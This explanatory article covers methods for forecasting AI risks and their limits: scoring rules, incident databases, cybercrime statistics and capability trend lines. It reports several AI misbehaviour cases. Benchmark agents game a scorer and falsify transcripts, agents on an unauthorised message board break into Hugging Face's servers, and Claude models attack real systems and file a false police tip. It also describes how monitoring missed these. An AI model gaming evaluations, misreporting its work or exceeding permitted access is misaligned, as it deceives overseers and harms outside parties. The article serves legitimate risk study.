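# Forecasting the risks of AI: methods, accuracy, and use in policy and public debate

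## What a risk forecast states and how it is scored

A risk forecast for artificial intelligence (AI) is a dated statement of how likely a specified harm is and how large it would be. AI companies, research institutes, government bodies and individual forecasters make such statements about fraud, cyberattacks, epidemics and the loss of human control over AI systems. Risk forecasting is older than AI: nuclear engineers estimate how often a reactor will fail, insurers price rare disasters, and forecasting tournaments rank people by how well they predict elections and wars. AI is harder to forecast than most of these subjects because the technology changes from year to year and the gravest harms people fear from it have never happened. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review with expert advisers from over 30 countries, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say governments face an "evidence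 dilemma", because early rules may turn out useless and waiting for firm evidence may let serious harm through.

### Hazard, capability, harm and risk

Suppose a chatbot can write an email that looks exactly like one from a customer's bank. Writing that email is a capability, which means something an AI system can do in skilled hands, whether or not anyone uses it that way. The same ability is a hazard to the bank's customers. The engineering standards body IEC defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm", and the harm here is the money a customer loses to a thief. IEC (2013) defines risk as the combination of how probable the harm is and how bad it would be. French has one word, *risque*, for both hazard and risk, and English speakers often use "hazard" and "risk" interchangeably.

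For the hazard to lead to harm, someone has to ask for the email and get the request past the developer's safeguards, the spam filter has to miss it, the customer has to believe it, and the bank has to let the payment through. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, object that public estimates of AI risk largely stop at measuring capability, which is only an input to a risk estimate and is measured in the wrong units. A test yields a percentage of tasks solved, while a regulator needs something like dollars stolen per year. If a new model's emails fool readers twice as often, losses double only if filters catch the same share and thieves send the same number, but thieves may well send ten times as many.

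"Risk" also has a looser meaning in business. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) compares ISO/IEC Guide 51, the safety standard that the definition above comes from, with ISO 31000, a general standard for managing organisations. ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and that effect can be positive. Forecasts of harm to the public need the safety definition, because under ISO 31000 a wave of fraud that cost the public a lot of money but cost an AI company nothing might barely count as a risk to the company's objectives.

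### What a forecast has to state

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology a well-formed question: what is the chance that in 2028 people will cause an epidemic that kills more than 100,000? It also asked 22 superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts. The median expert's estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if large language models, the technology behind chatbots, could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

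That forecast names an event, a size, a date and a condition. A usable forecast also needs a way of settling it, which is where most problems arise. *Question writing and submission guidelines*, from the large forecasting platform Metaculus, asks question writers to define their terms, give units and dates, name an authoritative source and plan for the possibility that the source stops publishing. It also includes a Clairvoyance Test, following the forecasting researcher Phil Tetlock. A question passes if someone who could see the future could tell whether the event had happened. One example given of a question that does poorly on this test is "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" Even a clairvoyant would have to ask what counts as a goal and how to tell one goal from another. The remedy is to replace the big question with several narrow ones that a stranger could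 check.

Narrow wording has problems too, because a question can resolve contrary to what happened. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a question on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea did, but the question resolved as "no" because the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense and none came. Forecasters who had correctly predicted the launch were scored as wrong. The epidemic forecast could run into a similar problem. In a later survey for the same institute, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues specify that "human-caused" covers laboratory accidents as well as deliberate releases, but this doesn't settle who decides whether an epidemic was human-caused. Investigators argued for years over the origin of Covid-19, and an epidemic in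 2028 could likewise have a known death toll but no agreed cause.

A scenario is a weaker claim than a forecast. The IPCC's *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages* defines a scenario in climate research as a coherent and plausible description of a possible future, and says a projection becomes a forecast when someone labels it "most likely". A story in which one gang runs a million tailored bank scams from a laptop is a scenario. It becomes a forecast when someone adds "by the end of 2027, with a probability of 20%" and a way of checking it.

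*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) describes a risk assessment as a systematic way to identify, evaluate and report a system's risks. Assessors can include forecasts, but they often use grades instead. The UK's National Risk Register, for example, places pandemics, cyberattacks and other threats on a grid by likelihood and impact.

People issue warnings to prompt action. The warning that "AI could help terrorists" may deserve a great deal of attention, but nobody can score it because no course of events would prove it wrong. A warning that works may also prevent the event it warned about. Forecasts share this problem, and Metaculus tries to avoid questions where the published probability could change the outcome.

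### Base rates and conditional forecasts

Forecasters often start from a base rate, meaning how often a kind of event has happened in the past. Banks see so much fraud that the base rate for the scam email is easy to find. The base rate for epidemics started by people is harder to find because there are few possible cases, and it depends on whether one counts every accidental release, only deliberate attacks, or only attacks by a single person. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* counts only attacks by a single person, and builds a starting figure from historical cases and comparable classes of event. It then adjusts for AI. If AI let an extra 10 in every 100 science graduates make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The starting figure has thin historical support,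 and the adjustment rests on judgement because there are no past cases to base it on.

Both this estimate and the 1.5% are conditional forecasts, written P(A|B), the probability of A given that B happens. Such a forecast can be scored only if B happens, at which point it becomes an ordinary forecast. Here B happened early. The Forecasting Research Institute and the research group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched the virologists in April 2025. Some months later, Parry and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters and experts about 2028. Although the condition for the 1.5% estimate had been met, the median was again 0.3%, for a slightly wider event that also counted $1 trillion in damage. The panels differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a conditional forecast is a weak guide to what forecasters will believe once the condition is met.

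A conditional probability is not a causal claim, so the step from 0.3% to 1.5% does not by itself show how much the capability would add to the risk. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, gives a medical parallel. People with high vitamin D levels are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke, and randomised trials suggest that the vitamin itself does little. Statisticians write the probability of A when someone brings B about as P(A|do(B)), to distinguish it from P(A|B), the probability of A when B is observed.

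An invented example shows how large the gap can be. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. With fast progress the yearly risk of an epidemic is 2%, with slow progress 0.2%, and the virology test has no influence on either figure. AI passes the test in 90% of the fast worlds and 10% of the slow ones. Then:

- risk if AI passes = 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 0.2% = 1.82%
- risk if AI fails = 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 0.2% = 0.38%

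One conditional forecast is almost five times the other, but the ability to pass the test caused none of that difference. A law that stopped models from passing the test and changed nothing else would save no lives. The underlying capability may matter a great deal, but the two medians alone are not enough to tell how much.

The same difficulty arises when a forecast is conditional on a decision, because the forecast reflects both the decision's effects and the circumstances that led to it. Dynomight gives the example of forecasting the chance of nuclear war if the US president orders a no-fly zone over Ukraine. The order would be dangerous in itself, and it would also suggest that the president was inclined to do other dangerous things. Similarly, a government that bans an AI model may have seen something alarming in it, so the forecast risk could be higher with a ban than without one, even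 if the ban reduces the risk.

Forecasters can narrow the gap by adding conditions. Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that if two forecasts assume the same state of the economy, the same presence or absence of war and the same values for everything else that matters, and differ in only one factor, the difference between them starts to look causal. Ten yes-or-no factors make 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human panel but perhaps not for an AI forecaster. Checking the forecasts is even harder, because only one combination actually happens. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute therefore use Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on.

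A randomised trial establishes cause only for what it measures. The nonprofit Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Parry and colleagues report that 6.6% of the internet group and 5.2% of the language-model group completed all three core tasks, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. This is causal evidence about novices doing laboratory work in mid-2025. When the survey asked people to imagine a later trial with 25% success against 5%, their median forecast of a major outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, but that forecast is conditional on the imagined result and is not causal evidence about outbreaks.

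### The Brier score

Once an event has happened or failed to happen, the usual way to mark a forecast is the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − outcome)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A 10% forecast of an event that happens scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, and a 90% forecast of the same event scores 0.01. Anyone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. (Some papers add up the squared errors for both outcomes, which doubles every figure.)

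The square is there for a reason. If the true probability is q, a forecast of p will score on average

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster cannot change the last term, and the first is smallest when p equals q. Forecasters therefore get their best expected score only by reporting the probability they actually believe. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) gives the proof and the technical term for such a score, "strictly proper".

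The guarantee holds only on average. A single score of 0.81 does not show that the forecaster was wrong to say 10%, since events with a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. It takes many settled questions to tell a good forecaster from a mediocre one.

### Why rare harms resist scoring

Rare events cause two problems for the Brier score. The milder one is that the score can favor a forecaster who calls a possible event impossible. *The problem with the Brier score* compares forecasts of 0% and 25% for an event whose true probability is 10%. By the formula above, the 0% forecast averages 0.100 and the 25% forecast averages 0.1125, so the 0% forecast scores better. For a harm such as an epidemic, most people would want the opposite ranking.

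Averaging over mixed questions makes this worse. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a set of 50 questions about events with even chances and 50 about events with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who predicts all the rare events correctly and guesses on the rest averages about 0.125. A forecaster who is clueless about the rare events but does somewhat better than guessing on the even ones averages about 0.10, which is the better score. A good average may therefore reveal very little about how well someone forecasts disasters. A logarithmic score, based on the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, partly addresses this because a forecast of zero receives an unlimited penalty if the event occurs.

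No formula can make up for missing events, though, and this is the more serious trouble. Take 0.3% and 1.5% as rival claims about the same yearly risk, and suppose that ten years pass without an epidemic of the specified kind:

- at 0.3% a year, the chance of ten quiet years is 0.997¹⁰ ≈ 0.97
- at 1.5% a year, it is 0.985¹⁰ ≈ 0.86

A decade without an epidemic favours the lower figure by about 1.13 to 1, so someone who began undecided between the two would end the decade 53% confident in the lower one. Reaching 10 to 1 would take about 190 years without an epidemic. A single epidemic in the decade would favour the higher figure by about 4.5 to 1.

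Even this is generous, because the calculation assumes that the risk is constant and the years are independent. Touzet and colleagues use phishing (scam emails like the one above) to explain why such assumptions fail. Attackers learn from their first hundred failures before they try again. AI models change too, so a decade without incident with the models of 2026 would be weak evidence about the models of 2036.

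The uncertainty in a figure like 0.3% is part randomness and part ignorance. The next toss of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time stays unpredictable however long one studies the coin. If a coin always lands the same way, and there is a 60% chance that it always lands heads, one toss removes the uncertainty. Uncertainty about AI risk is largely ignorance, as with the second coin, but no equivalent test is available. Some researchers prefer separate measures of belief and plausibility to a single probability, which hides the ignorance. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the median was 0.3% and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

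## Why harms are harder to observe than capability gains

Human-caused epidemics are so rare that forecasters have almost no cases to count. Fraud, wrongful arrests and faked videos are common, but the records of them are far worse than the records of what AI systems can do. With better records, these harms should be much easier to forecast than epidemics.

### Scores and harms

AI companies test new models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring AI systems. They tend to publish good results quickly because these attract customers, and since the tasks stay the same, anyone can compare scores from different months. For example, a benchmark called ExploitGym has 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a software flaw. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of the company's models had solved 198 of those tasks before July 2026. That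 month, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into another company's servers while working on ExploitGym. Although OpenAI knew exactly which tasks its models had never solved, it took more than a week to find out about the break-in.

Harm has no comparable scale. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did, gives each incident one entry, whatever its scale. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the entries that editors added from May to July 2026. Two are scams in which someone used AI-generated pictures of missing dogs to get Florida families to pay bogus vet bills. Another is a deadly US strike on an Iranian primary school, in which an AI-enabled targeting system reportedly played a part. A count of incidents therefore gives the two scams twice the weight of the strike. A scam network with 15,500 web domains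 also counts as one incident, as does a case in which automated moderation on the chat platform Discord reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake.

Weighting incidents by severity would help, but someone would have to decide how to compare harms as different as fake nude pictures of a schoolgirl and a robotaxi crash. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that engineers in older industries, such as nuclear and aerospace, can specify in advance how their systems fail. General-purpose AI works in open-ended settings, and its failures can be hard to notice. For example, a court citation made up by a chatbot looks just like a real one, so a lawyer can paste it into a brief without realizing it is fake.

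### How incident databases collect cases

Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, describes the AI Incident Database as a crowd-sourced repository of media reports. By the end of July 2026, its entry numbers had reached 1618. Editors added 148 of those entries from May to July, compared with 109 for February to April and 108 for the three months before that in Atherton's roundups. Stanford University's yearly AI Index takes its annual figures from the same database, and the consultancy RockCyber quotes them as 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that the figures for past years also change because editors keep adding old cases.

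The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, uses software to track AI incidents and hazards in the news. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news platform processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into one event. The monitor then picks out events that involve AI incidents or hazards. In early December 2026 the OECD showed about 19,660 of them, the newest being a police investigation into AI-assisted cheating in South Korean high school exams. That total was roughly twelve times the highest number in the AI Incident Database four months earlier. The gap comes from how each project finds and defines its cases, so a count of AI incidents has no meaning unless its source is given.

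A third project, the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, uses a language model to classify cases from the AI Incident Database by cause, type of harm and other features. This makes the cases easier to search, but it can't add cases that the database missed. All three projects depend on someone, usually a journalist, making the harm public.

### What a rising count can mean

The AI Index figures rose by 55% from 2024 to 2025. That could reflect more dangerous AI, more people using it, or more reporters and editors paying attention. The three multiply:

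recorded incidents = uses × harms per use × share of harms recorded

Nobody has good figures for the terms on the right, so the growth in use below is invented. The actual count grew by a factor of 362 / 233 ≈ 1.55.

- If use grew by 25% and the share recorded stayed the same, harms per use rose by 24% (1.55 / 1.25 ≈ 1.24).
- If use doubled and the share recorded stayed the same, harms per use fell by 22% (1.55 / 2 ≈ 0.78).
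- If use doubled and the share recorded rose by half, harms per use fell by 48% (1.55 / 3 ≈ 0.52).

The same rise in reported harms could therefore come from a technology that is getting more dangerous or one that is getting much safer. Dividing harms by use doesn't fully solve the problem. In the case where use doubles and reporting stays the same, each use is safer, but total harms still rise by 55%, and the police and hospitals have to deal with the total. It is also unclear what counts as a use. Robotaxi companies can divide crashes by miles driven, but there is no obvious common unit for a chatbot that answers a question about pasta and an agent that works on a company's servers overnight.

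The OECD notes that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Measuring incidents this way corrects for the press writing more about AI in general, but not for changes in how much AI is used. The share would also fall if the press ran more stories about AI companies' stock prices, even if AI were no safer.

The share of harms that gets recorded can depend heavily on one person, as the entries on Kosovo show. Atherton noticed reports of AI-manipulated media around an election there and worked backwards through local coverage to see what the international press had missed. At least 15 of the 148 new entries are about Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. The quarter's total was 39 higher than the previous quarter's, and without those 15 entries the increase would have been 24. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters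 as measures of how often harm occurs. The warning also applies to the quarterly total, which is made up of clusters like this one.

### Delay and silence

A benchmark score can come out on the day a company releases a model. Harms take longer to observe because people have to use the model, something has to go wrong, and somebody has to notice and write about it. Entries added to the database in mid-2026 include a wrongful arrest in Maryland in June 2021, after police allegedly relied on a facial recognition lead, and a stroke during sinus surgery in May 2023, to which an AI-enabled navigation system allegedly contributed. Another case, in which an Indian company-law tribunal reportedly relied on AI-fabricated precedents in August 2024, took almost two years to enter the database.

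These delays bias comparisons between years. Editors have had five years to add incidents from 2021 and hardly any time to add those from 2026, so the count for the latest year will tend to be too low. A forecaster who extrapolates from that count will also start too low.

Companies can be slow to find harms even in their own logs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which its Claude models had got into real outside systems. It found three and published them in July. In August, while preparing transcripts for outside evaluators, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the review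 found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. The wider search is reassuring, but it relied on a Claude model to judge the conduct of Claude models, and the first search had also seemed thorough until staff found the missing transcripts.

Many people who know about a harm prefer not to report it. Scammers have no reason to report their own crimes, and their victims may be embarrassed or see no point. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, notes that an unknown number of victims never report the crime. Firms have to consider how customers will react and what legal trouble might follow. About five weeks after OpenAI disclosed its part in the July break-in, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the attorney general of Alabama had subpoenaed the company. The investigation may be justified, but it could make other companies less willing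 to disclose similar incidents.

Developers' control over access can affect what outside investigators publish. OpenAI let staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, work on its premises to study the break-in, but kept the right to redact non-public information. In a footnote to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators say they knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. They say this affected judgment calls in drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions. This unusually candid admission suggests that what the public learns about such incidents is partly negotiated between developers and investigators.

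### Harms without an event

Some possible harms happen too gradually to ever be reported in the news as incidents. People may come to depend on AI for decisions they used to make themselves, lose skills they no longer practise, or stop trusting what they see and read. Atherton sorts the 148 new entries into ten groups, none of which is for dependence or loss of skill.

Suppose that years of working with AI make radiologists slightly worse at reading scans without it, so that they miss 12 tumours in every 1,000 instead of 10 (the numbers are invented). Among 100,000 patients with tumours, they would miss 1,200 instead of 1,000. No patient or doctor could identify the 200 people who were worse off, so there would be no specific case for a journalist to report or a database to record.

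The databases do record occasional visible failures. Several of the new entries involve courts punishing lawyers for citing cases that didn't exist, and they were recorded because each has a judge and a date. If lawyers in general are getting worse at checking their sources, the databases would include only those who got caught, and a rise in their number might just mean that judges had started checking. Loss of trust is also hard to track. In March 2026 the chatbot Grok reportedly labelled a genuine video of the Israeli prime minister, released to prove that he was alive, as a deepfake. A slow rise in the number of people who assume that any inconvenient video is fake would be worse, but harder to record than a single event like this because it would have no specific date.

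Measuring such changes takes repeated surveys, or tests of the same skills in people who do and don't use AI. Press coverage is a poor substitute. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts reports into 14 themes and finds that some are getting less coverage relative to others. This could mean that those harms have declined or that they have become too ordinary to be news.

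### When models behave differently in tests

Laboratory tests can catch dangerous behaviour before it causes harms that are hard to observe, but only if a model behaves in the test as it would outside. The results from ExploitGym give reason to doubt that it does. Many of the agents had found a way to get the answers without doing the tasks. From what they had read about the benchmark, they expected the scorer to check their transcripts and disqualify them. Hundreds of them then worked on ways to make the record look legitimate. METR found that agents had falsified some passages in roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined, all on a small scale. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't include the check that the agents were trying to fool.

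The models adapted to what they expected the grader to look at, and some altered the record that a human evaluator would read afterwards. The 7% figure comes from runs in which the model had joined an unauthorised message board, so it can't be used to estimate how common this is elsewhere. But these cases show that a transcript isn't always an accurate account of what a model did.

A test can also make a model look worse than it would be in use. In the four incidents at Anthropic, the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to real systems. Claude may have attacked them only because it mistook them for part of the simulation. Anthropic tested this by editing one transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real. It reports that its Claude Mythos 5 model still took offensive actions, while acknowledging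 a greater possibility of real harm. Anthropic nevertheless considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That is plausible, but the test did not reproduce those conditions. Even if a model behaves the same way in tests and in use, a few thousand tests will rarely reveal a failure that happens once in a million uses.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

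The public can try out released models but not those that companies use only internally. One such internal model carried out most of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The MIT AI Risk Repository classifies only 2% of recorded incidents as occurring before deployment. Either testing is very safe or outsiders seldom hear about what goes wrong in it, and events in the summer of 2026 make the second explanation seem more likely.

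OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert. Axios reports that on-call staff traced it to agents using the message board and decided the evaluation could continue. On July 5, after an outage, OpenAI's security team opened an incident and then rebuilt the affected system, which happened to wipe the board. The people leading that response didn't know the board existed or why it mattered. The evaluations resumed, and within days the agents had a new board.

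The agents got into Hugging Face's servers on July 11. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on July 16, but OpenAI didn't connect it to its own agents until July 20, the day after a separate alert. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

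Reaching the right conclusion took about eight weeks from the first sighting. The evidence was spread among different people at OpenAI, and each part looked minor by itself. Benchmark scores didn't help because the attack didn't improve them. The victim, Hugging Face, noticed first, and it is a technology company with staff who monitor its servers. A victim without such staff, such as a dentist's office, might never have known.

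The full extent of the incident was hard to establish even afterwards. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board, about 700 of which took part in the attack, and more than 70,000 messages and files. Its investigators had some 1,300 transcripts, each so long that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. Their data was also missing a small part of the activity. According to the news site The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, because investigators need to find out which safeguards were active, whether agents deceived anyone and whether training had encouraged the behaviour.

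Companies also may not have to disclose harms. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the model that carried out most of the breach. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's own network, the public might have heard nothing about the incident.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had its Claude Haiku 4.5 model make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Claude filled in a form there and indicated that it might have information about a case. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police didn't know until Anthropic told them 81 days later, on October 7. They then found the tip in the website's records, labeled as spam and never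 forwarded to them.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers this kind of behaviour and three others, such as getting around a restriction to reach data that required a fee. The company says the cases had minimal real-world impact. It didn't name the organisations involved, partly because they had asked it not to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are decent reasons, but without the names it is hard for an outsider to check the cases or match them with entries in a database.

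The spam filter in Philadelphia worked, so nobody had any reason to look at what it had blocked. Forecasters, however, need to know how much danger such safeguards are holding back. Suppose that AI systems send police forces 10,000 false tips a year and spam filters stop 99% of them, so detectives see 100. If the filters slip to 98%, detectives see 200, and AI appears to have become twice as dangerous even though it hasn't changed. If instead the number of false tips doubles and the filters improve to 99.5%, detectives still see 100. Forecasters could tell these cases apart only by counting the blocked tips, and nobody counted the one in the Philadelphia spam folder.

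### How much cybercrime is due to AI

Financial crime has better records than most harms. The FBI has collected public complaints about internet crime for 25 years, and its *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) gives losses in dollars, which provides a common unit. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* bases its forecasts of future losses on this series. Reported losses rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. The timing of this increase, after ChatGPT's release at the end of 2022, does not by itself show that AI caused it.

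For 2025, the FBI published a separate section on AI for the first time. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), a trade-press article, reports 22,364 AI-related complaints and $893 million in AI-related losses. That is about 4% of all losses that year. Even if AI-related losses had been zero in 2022, they would account for only 8% of the increase in total losses since then.

SecureWorld calls the $893 million a floor. It probably is one for losses involving AI, since victims can report AI only if they realise a scammer used it, and a good voice clone can sound just like a relative. But some of those victims would have lost the same money to a scammer who didn't use AI. The figure could therefore understate how often criminals use AI and overstate the losses AI has caused.

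The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. AI may make scams more lucrative, or people who lose a lot of money may look harder into how it happened and discover that AI was involved.

Estimating the share of cybercrime losses caused by AI requires knowing what losses would have been in 2025 without it, which nobody can observe. The reported total also depends on how many victims come forward, and 2025 was the first year with more than a million complaints. A forecaster can predict the total quite well without knowing any of this, so a correct prediction provides evidence about cybercrime but little about AI.

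### Harms that are easy to see

Some harms are visible. A man in Washington who lost $13,000 after hearing what seemed to be his daughter's voice can report how much he lost, when, and how. People who make deepfakes of politicians want as many viewers as possible. Scams and impersonation are the largest of Atherton's groups, with 27 of the 148 new entries, followed by political influence operations with 25. In MIT's tracker, the most common purpose of the AI systems involved is making deepfake videos. In one version, 329 of the 426 incidents in one domain were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation.

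Harms like these may be overcounted. Many titles in the AI Incident Database include the word "purportedly" because nobody has established that AI was involved, and a convincing fake made by hand could easily be included. The database also counts attempts as well as successes. One entry covers an attempted fraud over WhatsApp that used a fake video of the head of Veriff. Fake airport videos about one Kosovo politician have two entries, one for videos that showed voters supporting him and one for videos that showed voters opposing him. The number of entries mostly reflects which harms are easy to see, so ranking AI risks by that number would put deepfakes near the top and leave out the loss of professional skills.

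Fraud can make up too large a share of the incidents in AI databases even though most cases are never recorded there. The FBI received 22,364 AI-related complaints in 2025, nearly all presumably from Americans. The AI Index figure for that year, which covers all types of harm worldwide, is 362. The units differ, since a single incident can have thousands of victims, but that alone probably doesn't explain a gap of more than 60 to 1.

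## Extrapolating from measurements: capability trends and rare failures

Because records of harm are patchy, many forecasters work from laboratory measurements. Some fit a trend to the scores of past AI models and extend it to estimate when a future model will reach a dangerous level of skill. Others test an existing model a few thousand times and estimate how often it will fail in a billion uses.

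### How METR builds a time horizon

METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, also produces the best-known chart of AI progress. The chart shows each model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person.

METR starts by hiring professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and timing them on self-contained tasks that a program can score, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) count 228 tasks in the version of the task set they analysed, typically with about four human attempts at each. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long.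 For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable timings and relied on an expert's estimate.

An AI agent then tries each task about six times. It fails more often on long tasks than on short ones, and METR fits a curve to the decline:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the task's length in minutes. METR picks α and β to match the model's results. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β).

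A hypothetical model with α = 3.6 and β = 0.6 has a 50% horizon of 2⁶ = 64 minutes. The curve gives it a 77% chance of completing a 16-minute task and a 23% chance of completing one that takes a little over four hours. Its 80% horizon is only about 13 minutes, so the horizon is much shorter for people who need reliable work.

The 50% success rate that defines a time horizon is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success on any one task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

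The horizon measures how hard tasks are by how long they take people. People often mistake it for the time an agent can work on its own, but agents usually finish the tasks several times faster than people do. The human in the comparison is new to the project, like a freelancer on the first day, and someone who knew the code would probably need less time.

### From a trend line to a date

METR plots horizons against release dates on a scale where every doubling takes up the same space. The points fall close to a straight line, so horizons have grown exponentially. Nguyen and Fithian point out that release dates aren't used to estimate the horizons, so the method doesn't guarantee this result. METR also tried linear and hyperbolic growth on models released up to March 2025, and both fitted worse. An S-shaped curve would allow for an eventual slowdown, but until growth slows, tiny changes in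 the data can move the predicted ceiling enormously.

In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Two numbers like these are enough to produce a date:

time to threshold = doubling time × log₂(threshold / current horizon)

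Suppose the threshold is a working month of 167 hours (a 2,000-hour year divided by twelve). That is 6.2 times the current horizon, or about 2.6 doublings.

- At 3.6 months per doubling, models get there in 9 to 10 months, around September 2027.
- At seven months per doubling, the pace METR estimated in early 2025, they take about 18 months, until late spring 2028.

Errors in the human timings also affect the forecast. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the timings treated as uncertain. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that size equals 1.2 doublings, so at the current pace it would shift the date when AI reaches a horizon of one working month by a little over four months. METR also ignores human attempts that failed. Counting them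 raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, which would make that date one or two months earlier.

The blogger couldn't test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest engineers. If it did, the times recorded for the long tasks are shorter than an average professional would need, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Time horizons are measured on one organisation's tasks, mostly in software. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, is a broader measure that combines scores from many benchmarks. It needs many because benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, meaning that the best models score so high that their scores no longer show which is better.

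The index links old and new benchmarks in the way that examiners compare students who sat different exams. If models A and B took an old test, and B and C took a new one, B's two results make it possible to compare A with C. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a statistical model that estimates a capability for each AI model and a difficulty for each benchmark. In simplified form:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

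C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and s is how steeply scores rise on that benchmark. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. One version of GPT-5 mini, with an index value of about 142, scored 78% on a practice version of a US mathematics competition and 19% on the much harder FrontierMath.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the 2025 paper behind the index, uses the approach to make simple forecasts and detect sudden accelerations. Because the index combines so many tests, its units have no meaning by themselves. We can say that the index rose twice as fast this year as last, but not that a model at 150 is twice as capable as one at 75. Forecasting when AI will manage a month of programming requires converting index points into hours, which adds further error.

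### Saturated tests and changed tasks

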